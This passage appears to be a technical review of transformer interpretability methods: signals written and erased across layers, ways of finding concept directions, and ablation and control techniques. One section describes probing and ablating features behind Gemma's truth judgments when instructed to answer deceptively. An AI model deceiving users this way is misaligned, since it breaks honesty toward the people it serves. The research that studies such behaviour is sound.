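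The replacement test shows that L0H2 pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text, so the head cannot be computing the answer from the prompt. This constant push could still raise the token's logit if nothing removed it. The evidence that most of the push does not reach the output comes from the projection ratios and the correlation, which the researchers measured on other text. Prompts like these should be easy to construct for many heads whose output depends little on the text, because in a large vocabulary some tokens will align with almost any vector a head might write.

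L0H2's constancy may also help explain how attention heads can erase its output. A head in layer 2 copies information from other positions to the one where it writes. To cancel L0H2's output at a position, it must attend to that position or to others where L0H2 wrote something similar. If L0H2 writes nearly the same vector everywhere, the head can attend to almost any position. A signal that differed from token to token would be harder for attention heads to remove, though an erasure neuron, which reads only its own position, could still remove it.

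Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one small model, and that how far the result generalises is an open question. When using attribution, they advise testing many prompts, especially ones with different correct answers. A constant push towards "bottom" raises a head's attribution score when "bottom" is correct and lowers it when "top" is correct, so the effect tends to average out. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another run and recomputes the later layers. This captures indirect effects, including those that pass through an erasing component.

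### Larger models

Large language models contain a much bigger signal that early layers write and late layers remove. At a few tokens, usually the first one in the text, a few entries of the stream grow far beyond their normal range. Researchers call these values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes the huge values, and the MLP in layer 31 of 32 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The layers in between add values to these entries that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

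There is evidence that the network uses these values before removing them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on Llama 3 8B that removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token. Normally, many heads in later layers direct much of their attention to that token regardless of its meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. Without the MLP's output, no sinks formed at any depth.

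Massive activations therefore fit all three steps better than L0H2 does, although Sun and colleagues did not cut the path between the writing and removing layers to confirm that one responds to the other. They found that after normalisation, the tokens carrying these activations all look nearly the same, so the values hold almost no information about the text. The late layers may remove them for a reason that has little to do with storage space, because such large values would dominate the divisor in the final normalisation and shrink the contribution of everything else.

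Evidence about more ordinary signals is less direct. McGrath and colleagues inferred that late MLP layers erase signals in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, based on how those layers responded to ablation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B, using 10 school maths problems. The cosine was mostly positive in the early layers, largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and abruptly turned positive around the middle. The researchers interpret negative values as layers erasing features and positive values as layers strengthening them.

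This seems to conflict with Gerstner and Schütze's finding that depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers of gated models, including Llama. But one study measured whole layers and the other measured individual neurons, and a layer can write along the stream even if some of its neurons write against what they read. The layer-level cosine is also imprecise. A layer that removes one feature and strengthens another by the same amount scores about zero, and a negative score does not identify which component's output the layer removed. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that superposition complicates their interpretation and that the cosine does not capture new features written by the same layer.

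A low cosine can occur without any erasure. Oskin added artificial directions to the stream of the 12-layer model and measured the cosine between each added direction and the resulting change in the final stream. The cosine was about 0.11 for directions added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11. An added vector of length 1 could remain intact and still produce the early figure if later layers responded by writing a vector of length 9 at right angles to it. The cosine would then be 1/√82, or about 0.11, while the projection ratio would still be 1. Oskin describes early additions as buried under what follows them, which fits this explanation better than removal.

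One of Oskin's results looks more like removal. Most directions lasted better the later Oskin added them, but directions that the unembedding reads lasted less well when added just before the last layer than when added slightly earlier. Oskin takes this to mean that the last layer uses up such content. The result would also fit the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found at the very end of GPT-2, which has the same architecture as Oskin's model.

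### Used information that stays in the stream

A network can use a signal without later removing it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and examined 17 that need both attention layers to do so. In these models, the first attention layer gathers information about which number comes next, and the first MLP reads that information and passes it on to the second attention layer.

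In these models, the first attention layer's output normally stays in the stream. The researchers subtracted it as soon as the first MLP had read it, so that nothing later could use it directly. On 500 random lists per model, the prediction stayed the same at 98.5% or more of positions in every model, and at 99.9% on average.

Gatmiry and colleagues describe this output as "discarded" after use, but the researchers removed it themselves. The test also can't rule out that the second layer normally cancels the output, because subtracting it beforehand leaves that layer with nothing to cancel.

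A second test avoids this problem. The researchers let both layers run normally and subtracted the first MLP's output just before the final prediction. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of predictions stayed the same. The subtraction either removed the output from the stream or, if the second layer had already cancelled it, left its negative there. Either way, the final step was largely insensitive to that output, so clearing it would have made little difference to these models' predictions. In the other five models, only 2% to 47% of predictions stayed the same, because the final step still depended on information from the MLP.

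GELU-4L may differ from these models because its leftover signal would distort predictions if it stayed. L0H2's output overlaps with the unembedding vectors of tokens such as "bottom", so leaving it in place would push the model towards those tokens in every context. A signal that barely overlaps with the unembedding vectors can stay without doing any harm. On this explanation, which neither study tested, GELU-4L removes L0H2's output to prevent the distortion, and any space this frees is a side effect.

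## Finding a direction that stands for a concept

L0H2's output was easy to track because its source was known. A researcher who wants to ablate a concept, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, has no known component to start from and must first find the direction that represents the concept. Methods for finding it optimise different things, so they can return very different directions for the same concept.

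### Difference in means

The simplest method uses two sets of texts that differ only in the concept, such as sentences with a plural subject and the same sentences with a singular one. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(plural) − mean(singular)

Dividing d by its length gives the direction. For example, a toy stream might hold (1, −1) for *cat*, (3, 1) for *cats*, (3, 3) for *dog* and (5, 5) for *dogs*. The plural average is (4, 3) and the singular average is (2, 1), so d = (2, 2) and the direction is (0.71, 0.71). Making either noun plural adds (2, 2), and changing *cat* to *dog* adds (2, 4).

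The method captures every average difference between the two sets, even those unrelated to the concept. If the plural sentences are also longer, d will partly represent length. The difference can also vary from pair to pair, which the average doesn't show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by measuring the cosine between d and the difference within each pair. *Cats* minus *cat* and *dogs* minus *dog* both equal (2, 2), so the cosine is 1 for both pairs. Pairing *cats* with *dog* and *dogs* with *cat* leaves d unchanged but lowers the average cosine to 0.14, so the check is only informative if the pairs are well matched.

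A direction found at one layer can also be a poor guide to the same concept several layers later. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) calculated mean-difference directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and compared the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which each concept takes shape. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

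### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept from the stream:

P(plural) = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to reduce errors on labelled examples, and w divided by its length is the probe's direction. This objective rewards separating the two groups rather than describing how they differ.

In the toy stream, the components along d are 2.83 for *cats* and 7.07 for *dogs*, but 0 for *cat* and 4.24 for *dog*, so no threshold separates plural from singular. A probe trained on these four points, with no penalty on large weights, learns the direction (0.89, −0.45). Because this direction is at right angles to the difference between *cat* and *dog*, both plurals have a component of 2.24 along it and both singulars have 1.34, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

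The best direction for recognising a concept can be a poor choice for removing it. The probe's direction has a cosine of only 0.32 with d, so ablating it would leave 95% of the distance between the plural and singular averages, whereas ablating d would remove all of it.

Most probes penalise large weights. With equal-sized groups, a strong penalty pulls w towards d, so the direction of w depends on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

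### Directions found without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most. It doesn't use labels, so the direction represents the concept only if the concept is the main source of variation. In the toy stream, the first principal component is (0.53, 0.85), which has a cosine above 0.99 with the direction from *cat* to *dog*. It therefore represents which animal the noun names rather than the noun's grammatical number.

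Matched pairs can help. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that applies PCA to the differences within pairs, after subtracting their average. But that average is the direction the difference-in-means method finds. In the toy stream, subtracting it leaves nothing, because both pairs differ by (2, 2). Reversing the order of half the pairs before averaging avoids this. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so researchers need labelled examples to decide which end means "plural". The sign doesn't matter for ablation, because subtracting the component along v or along −v gives the same result.

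Singular vectors are computed from the network's weights instead of its activations. For a matrix of read vectors, the first singular vector is the direction to which the neurons respond most strongly in total, and each later one is the strongest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. If one neuron reads (1, 0) and another reads (0.6, 0.8), the singular vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), and neither matches either neuron's read vector. Singular vectors describe the layer as a whole and need not correspond to single concepts.

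A neuron's read vector is a more natural candidate, because the activation function applies to each neuron's dot product separately. For example, a researcher can look for a neuron that responds to plural nouns and use its read vector as the direction for that concept. This method fails if the network spreads the concept over many neurons, or if the neuron also responds to unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders try to solve this by learning thousands of candidate directions at once. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the usual form:

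z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A common training objective is to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each token. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The objective doesn't refer to grammatical number, so the researcher has to search for a matching feature afterwards. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) did this by correlating each feature's activation with labels for the concept.

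An autoencoder never reconstructs activations exactly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. The reconstructed activations had an average cosine of 0.89 with the originals, and the normalised squared error was 0.21. If a concept lies in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, no feature will represent it.

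All of these methods can return a single direction, which suits a concept with two values, such as grammatical number in English (singular or plural), but a concept such as "country" has many values. Appapogu and colleagues compared 10 methods on six many-valued concepts in four models and found that multidimensional subspaces offset from zero steered the models' output more reliably than single directions.

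### Kearney's comparison of six sets

Before finding erase and preserve neurons, Kearney tested which ready-made directions in GPT-2 Medium best represent linguistic concepts. The 12 concepts included whether a token is a plural noun, an adverb or a repeat of an earlier token. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens with the property and 5,000 without it from the Brown Corpus, matching the two sets by token identity and position where possible.

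Kearney measured the stream's component along every direction in a set, chose the threshold that best separated the two groups on half the tokens, and tested it on the other half. The set's score was the accuracy of its single best direction, with 50% expected by chance. For plural nouns, the scores after the attention layer in layer 4 and at the end of layer 11 were:

| Set of directions | Layer 4 | Layer 11 |
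|---|---|---|
| Neurons' read vectors | 90% | 76% |
| Neurons' write vectors | 84% | 68% |
| Individual entries of the stream | 72% | 69% |
| Singular vectors of the read weights | 66% | 68% |
| Singular vectors of the write weights | 67% | 67% |
| Singular vectors of the activations | 66% | 67% |

Read vectors did best on most concepts, and write vectors usually came second. Kearney suggested that write vectors do well because many of them resemble read vectors in the same layer. Erase neurons would contribute to the write vectors' performance as much as preserve neurons, because a threshold works equally well on v and −v.

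The comparison gives neurons one advantage: each layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the best read vector is chosen from more candidates than the best singular vector. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 20 percentage points on 5,000 test tokens, but a larger set of overlapping directions is more likely to contain one close to the concept. Kearney's tables also stop at layer 11, although GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers.

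Even the best directions did poorly on some concepts. No direction in any set exceeded 66% on whether a token is the subject of its verb. Kearney compared existing directions, so the results don't show how a neuron's read vector compares with a mean difference or a trained probe.

### Decoding a concept and using it

All of Kearney's scores measure whether someone with access to the stream can decode a concept from it. The network itself may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation reads.

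Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found what looks like such a leftover in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in hidden words. They gave it sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the verb hidden, and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Probes could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but when the researchers removed the number information that probes could find at the subject noun, one layer at a time, this harmed verb agreement only up to layer 8. By the later layers, the model had presumably already passed the information on.

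*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens did change the answer, even though probes could decode little about the count from them. A search guided only by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong layer.

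In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested directions by their effect on the model's predictions. One of their 29 tasks uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". They replaced the stream's component along a direction in one sentence with its value from the other, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb. They reported this as the change in log odds, so a score of 3 means the odds rose about 20-fold.

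In Pythia-6.9B, probe directions averaged 3.42 across all tasks, mean differences 2.91, PCA 1.81 and random directions 0.01. Linear discriminant analysis scored only 0.27. This method multiplies d by the inverse of the covariance within each group, which favours directions that separate the groups cleanly, like the probe in the toy example. Swapping the component along that toy direction would move *cats* only a tenth of the way towards the singular average along d, which makes the low score less surprising.

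Distributed alignment search scored 9.95, by far the highest. It trains the direction to produce the desired change in output, so a high score might show only that the training works. To check, Arora and colleagues trained directions this way to make the model predict "dog" or "give" in place of the correct words. After they subtracted each method's score on such arbitrary tasks, distributed alignment search scored 2.48, below both probes (3.79) and mean differences (2.85). A direction trained to change the output can do so without representing the concept.

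Some results that sound causal are only about decoding. Henry called a mean-difference direction causal because ablating it reduced the separation between the two groups in the residual stream by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. A smaller separation doesn't establish that the model's predictions changed.

### Sixteen features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They gave Gemma factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They found the probe direction by regressing the layer-20 stream on whether each statement was true and whether it contained a negation. This direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

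They had good reason not to use an ordinary logistic probe. The features it relied on changed with the penalty on its weights, even though its accuracy on the training data stayed at 98% or more. With the strongest penalty, only about 4 of its 30 highest-weighted features matched those of the probe without a penalty.

The researchers ranked the autoencoder's features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and by how much a small change in the feature's activation altered the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The two rankings had only 2 of their top 16 features in common. They then took 16 features from the overlap between longer versions of the two lists, and compared the effects of removing different parts of the stream:

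| What they removed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features both aligned with the probe and affecting the logits | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the 16 most aligned features affected the verdicts less than removing the shared features did, even though it took more than twice as much out of the stream and shifted the probe's reading more.

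The title *Decodability is Not Causality* overstates these results. The probe's direction did affect behaviour, but choosing features only by their alignment with it failed. A feature contributes to the probe's output in proportion to its alignment times its activation. One with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activation, 16 features flipped 17.6% of verdicts, almost as many as the whole direction did.

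Ablation also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to promote the answer "True" whether or not it is correct. The evidence comes from one layer of one model under one instruction. The 16 random features are also not a matched control for the whole direction, which should be compared with a random direction.

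### Readable from the start, but without effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked probe directions through the training of six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints per model. By the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000, probes could already decode the target variable almost perfectly in every model. At that step, the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance, and they improved only much later.

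Xun then added the probe's direction to the stream and measured whether the correct answer became more likely relative to the other answers. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the direction made the correct answer less likely. Only the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 showed a significant benefit, and that benefit had disappeared by step 16,000.

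Most of these models never showed a causal effect, although the paper's subtitle is *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*. The one positive result is weak evidence of such an effect, since about two of 48 comparisons would pass Xun's threshold by chance. The probes' early success may also mean less than it appears to, because the tasks use controlled templates. A probe at step 1,000 might be detecting a difference in wording that the model has not yet learned to connect with the answer.

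Xun's intervention adds directions to the stream, so its results do not show that ablating those directions would have no effect. A model could depend on information already in the stream and still ignore more of it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined ablation in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Many task variables were easy to decode, but ablating the probe directions had weak effects, or effects similar to those of random controls. Tiwari and colleagues found a clear effect from ablating theirs, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show whether ablating its direction will have an effect.

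### When different directions represent the same concept

Two directions with a seemingly high cosine similarity may still not be similar enough for ablation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to find the direction that distinguishes positive from negative words in film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. The paper concluded that all five were noisy approximations of a single direction.

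This is reasonable, but the noise changes the effect of an intervention. If two directions have a cosine of 0.73, ablating one removes only 53% of a signal along the other. Tigges and colleagues also tested the five methods in Pythia-1.4B by swapping the components along each direction between positive and negative review phrases. The direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, and the other four did so in 12% to 17%.

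Directions that are almost orthogonal can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared directions meant to make models' written reasoning reflect what had influenced their answers. Directions trained for their effect on the output had cosines of at most 0.04 in magnitude with mean-difference directions in all three models, but they changed behaviour to a comparable degree.

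Two directions can affect a model's output in similar ways without representing the same concept. One direction might represent a plural subject while another only raises the logit of "are", and both would change the verb in "The author is". Testing a second behaviour that depends on grammatical number could distinguish them. The plural direction should also make the model more likely to refer back to the subject as "they", while the direction that raises the logit of "are" might not.

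Another test is to remove one direction and see whether the other still affects the model's output. Lasri and colleagues did a version of this with nouns and verbs in BERT. Removing the number information found in nouns disrupted agreement when they did it at the noun, but had little effect at the masked verb. Removing the information found in verbs did not disrupt agreement when they did it at the noun. BERT therefore represents "plural" differently for the two parts of speech, although a single probe could read number almost perfectly from both. Removing what that shared probe had found disrupted agreement at the noun but hardly changed it at the verb.

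## Ways to remove a neuron or a direction

Ablating a component removes everything it writes, while ablating a direction removes what all components have written along that direction. Suppose a toy stream starts at (0, 0), a head adds (2, 1), and a neuron that does not depend on the head adds (1, 3), giving h = (3, 4). Ablating the head leaves (1, 3). Ablating the direction v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), because it removes the first coordinate of both outputs.

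In both cases, researchers have to choose a replacement value and the layers and tokens at which to apply it.

### The formulas

Let c(x) be a component's output on an input x. The three most common replacements are:

- zero ablation: c(x) → 0
- mean ablation: c(x) → the average of c over a reference set of inputs
- resample ablation: c(x) → c(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random, called the donor

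A neuron always writes along the same vector, so ablating it only requires replacing one number, its activation. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) zero-ablated heads and MLP layers without changing the weights, by multiplying their outputs by zero at every token position.

For directions, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gives a formula that covers all three cases. If v has length 1 and m is the replacement value, then

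h′ = h − ((h·v) − m)v

This sets the stream's component along v to m and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. With m = 0 it reduces to h − (h·v)v, the basic form of directional ablation. In the toy stream, h·v is 3. If the average component along v is 2 and the donor's is −1, the results are:

| Replacement | m | Result for h = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (0, 4) |
| Average | 2 | (2, 4) |
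| Donor's value | −1 | (−1, 4) |

A stream that started at (9, 4) would give the same three results, so none of them carries any information about the original component along v.

The formula only works if v has length 1. With (2, 0) in place of (1, 0), the dot product would be 6, and subtracting 6 × (2, 0) would leave (−9, 4). To remove several directions, a researcher must first make them orthogonal to one another. Without this step, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), and then removing (0.6, 0.8) gives (−1.92, 1.44), which again has a component along the first direction.

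### Why zero is not neutral

Suppose the component along v is 20 for singular nouns and 24 for plural ones. Setting it to zero erases the difference, but also moves every noun by at least 20 units, to a value far from any that later layers received in training. Setting it to the average, 22, also erases the difference but moves each noun by only 2 units. If zero ablation harms the model's predictions, the cause may be the size of the move rather than the loss of grammatical number.

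*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero-ablating an irrelevant component can push the inputs of later, relevant components outside their usual range. In its experiments, a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain good performance.

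Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) made an early search for a better replacement value in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They examined what they call attention neurons, the individual numbers that attention heads compute before writing to the stream. Most had values centred on zero, but a minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. The researchers proposed that each neuron has a default value, which it takes when the input contains nothing it responds to. They estimated this default as the neuron's most common value and used it as the replacement, a method they call peak ablation.

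Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models. The share of tokens that Mistral 7B predicted correctly fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Replacing the values with those from random or generated text reduced accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%. Peak, mean and zero ablation probably gave similar results because the three values nearly coincide for a neuron centred on zero. Peak ablation was not always the least harmful of the three. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, it gave the lowest accuracy when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

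The value used to replace an erasure neuron's output can change what the experiment measures. Suppose earlier layers write either 4 or 6 along r, equally often, and the neuron writes back −0.8 times what it reads, which leaves 0.8 or 1.2. Zero ablation leaves 4 or 6. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's output with its average, −4, and leaves 0 or 2. Both widen the gap between the two signals from 0.4 to 2, but zero ablation also raises the average level from 1 to 5, so a change in behaviour after zero ablation could come from either. Mean ablation isolates the effect of the gap, but it would not reveal the neuron's main function if that is to keep the level low.

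Mean ablation also has weaknesses. The average depends on the reference set, so if every sentence in the set has a plural subject, the average encodes a plural subject too, and mean ablation leaves the concept in place. The average can also be a value that never occurs, as when a neuron whose activation is always either 2 or 10 has an average of 6.

Resample ablation replaces a component with its value on another real input, called the donor, so the replacement is always a value the model can produce. However, it also inserts the donor's information, so a plural noun may receive the component of a singular one. Some researchers use counterfactual ablation, in which the donor matches the input in everything except the concept. This makes the replacement less likely to conflict with the rest of the residual stream, but it still carries information about the input.

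### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model's predictions. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or creates a combination of signals that it never met in training. They argue that a component's importance should depend only on deletion. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

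a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so the researchers start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average harm when the component is fixed at a, so that a* minimizes g. Zero ablation causes a harm of g(0), and mean ablation causes a harm of g at the component's average value. Resample ablation picks a at random, so its harm is an average of values of g, which cannot be lower than g(a*). The constant a* carries no information about the input, so deletion is already complete at a*. They therefore attribute any harm above g(a*) to spoofing.

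They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute at least two-thirds of the harm from mean-ablating a typical component on this task to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

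The choice of ablation method also affected the assessment of a circuit, a set of connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand as sufficient for this task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the harm. With other ablation methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits for which the harm was 84% to 85% lower than for the one found by hand, which made the hand-found circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the harm was only 29% lower for the best circuit of the same size.

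Training the constant can hide a component's function. If "John" were the answer to most of the prompts, the best constant might promote "John", and a head that computes the answer would seem unimportant. Li and Janson's prompts use varied names, but on a narrower task the result would need to be checked on prompts with different answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted optimal ablation but trains the constant to improve task performance instead of matching the original model's predictions. In principle, a constant trained this way could make the ablated model perform better than the intact one.

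### Removal at one layer or at every layer

After an ablation at one layer, later layers can write along the same direction again. In the toy stream, ablating v leaves (0, 4). Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads (0, 1) and writes (0.5, 0). Its activation is 4, so it adds (2, 0) and the stream becomes (2, 4). The neuron restores the component along v by computing it from what the ablation left in place.

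Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe the general case, in which directional ablation multiplies the stream h by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Later blocks start from the ablated stream Ph, but their outputs can add a component along v again, so P must be applied after every block to keep that component at zero. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B with a direction for asking a clarifying question instead of answering.

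Jalal-Kamali found this direction at layer 40 and removed it everywhere. No layer can then read anything along it, but the direction may represent something else at other layers, since Henry found that a concept's direction can change greatly over several layers. Armstrong instead estimated a separate direction for each layer and ablated these directions only within a band of layers. This fits each layer better, but a signal could return after the band ends. Both approaches make it harder to tell which layer used the information, so researchers who want to find that layer may prefer to ablate the direction at one layer at a time.

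### Removal at one token or at every token

Fel and colleagues note that if a researcher removes a concept at one token position, attention can bring it back from another. The removal can also come too late, as when Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number at the subject noun in the later layers of BERT.

Armstrong's experiments show this timing more directly. Armstrong fixed a model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how that answer shifted its reply to another question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the first answer's token, "Yes" or "No". Armstrong replaced the stream's "No" state at that token with its "Yes" state, one layer at a time. This reproduced the whole shift at early layers but usually had little effect at late layers, because information about the answer had already reached other positions. In the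 Qwen models, the effect dropped sharply after a point between 35% and 65% of the way through the network. Ablating the answer at that token alone would presumably also have little effect after that point.

Ablating at every token catches such copies, but it also disturbs tokens unrelated to the concept. The first token is especially vulnerable because many models store massive activations there. Armstrong took the replacement value m from ordinary text, leaving out the first token of each passage. Applying m to every token raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1,440%. Applying it to every token except the first raised perplexity by only 10%.

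In the other 18 instruction-tuned models, the increase was at most 1.3% when the ablation skipped the first token, and the ablation still removed at least 86% of the shift between answers. The average of ordinary tokens is a reasonable replacement for those tokens, but it may be far from the first token's normal value.

### Control directions

Because features overlap in superposition, removing almost any direction destroys some information. Researchers therefore compare their results with the effect of removing control directions.

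The usual control is ablating a random direction, which tests whether losing any one dimension would change the model's behaviour. This is a weak control because in a stream with d dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 1/d of the stream's squared length on average, or about 0.02% if d is 5,120. A direction that represents a concept usually accounts for more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), directions fitted to labelled texts accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random ones accounted for at most 0.26% on average.

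Removing the concept direction may therefore have a larger effect than removing a random one because it takes more out of the stream. Giving both directions the same length does not help, because ablation subtracts (h·v)v, whose length also depends on the stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its own control, a random subspace, cannot separate the effect of one particular subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily. A better control would be a random direction along which the stream varies about as much as it does along the concept direction.

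Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three kinds of control in an experiment that added directions instead of removing them. Their target direction made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistaken view. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, since directions of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. The target direction had an effect of 4.23 on the difference between two logits. The table shows the 95th percentile of this effect across the 320 controls of each kind.

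| Control direction | Explanation it tests | 95% of effects below |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction would have this effect | 2.35 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | Any direction along which the stream varies strongly would have this effect | 3.84 |
| Average of the differences within pairs, with random signs | The method finds an effective direction whatever the labels | 4.12 |

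No control of the first two kinds matched the target's effect, but four of the third kind exceeded it. These four had cosines above 0.80 with the target, so they were close to the target itself. The same thing happens with the toy nouns from the previous section. Both pairs differ by (2, 2), so averaging the differences with random signs gives (2, 2), (−2, −2) or zero. Rescaling either nonzero result to length 1 gives the plural direction or its exact opposite.

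In the Qwen experiment, 25.3% of the random-sign controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the target. This overlap would be a bigger problem for ablation, because ablating v has the same effect as ablating −v. The cosines were spread almost evenly around zero, so about half of these controls would remove at least a quarter of a signal along the target direction. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the results.

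Another solution is to subtract the target direction from the control before using it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this when removing a direction that represents whether a name has appeared earlier in a text. The step makes little difference for a random direction in a wide stream, because such a direction is already almost orthogonal to the target. It would matter for controls built from the same data as the target.

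*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) added learned directions in four models and compared their effects with those of random directions of the same length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions scaled to have the same effect on unrelated predictions. The learned directions had substantially larger effects than all three.

A single control direction is not enough, because it may happen to affect the behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding one random direction at the two highest strengths lowered a measure of social content in OLMo's output by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. A control that has no effect on the behaviour may also be too weak to be informative. Jalal-Kamali checked for this by comparing the text of the responses, and found that ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but hardly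 changed how often the model asked a clarifying question. The control therefore had some effect on the output, but the disturbance may still have been small, because one changed token can alter all the text that follows.

Experiments that remove whole components also need a random comparison. Keng and Sun ranked the heads and MLP layers of a Llama model by how well each alone predicted the right answer, then removed them in order. On questions about the meaning of medical terms, removing the top 20 reduced accuracy from 76% to chance, while removing random components reduced it much more slowly. On a test of whether a word was medical jargon, removing top-ranked or random components had similarly small effects. Without the random comparison, the small decline on the second test might have looked like evidence that the top-ranked components mattered more than others.

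### Networks with several streams

In a network with parallel streams, such as DeepSeek-V4, removing a direction from one stream can leave a copy in another. Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams per token to study how they share information. Each layer updates the streams as follows:

X′ = AX + bᵀF(cX)

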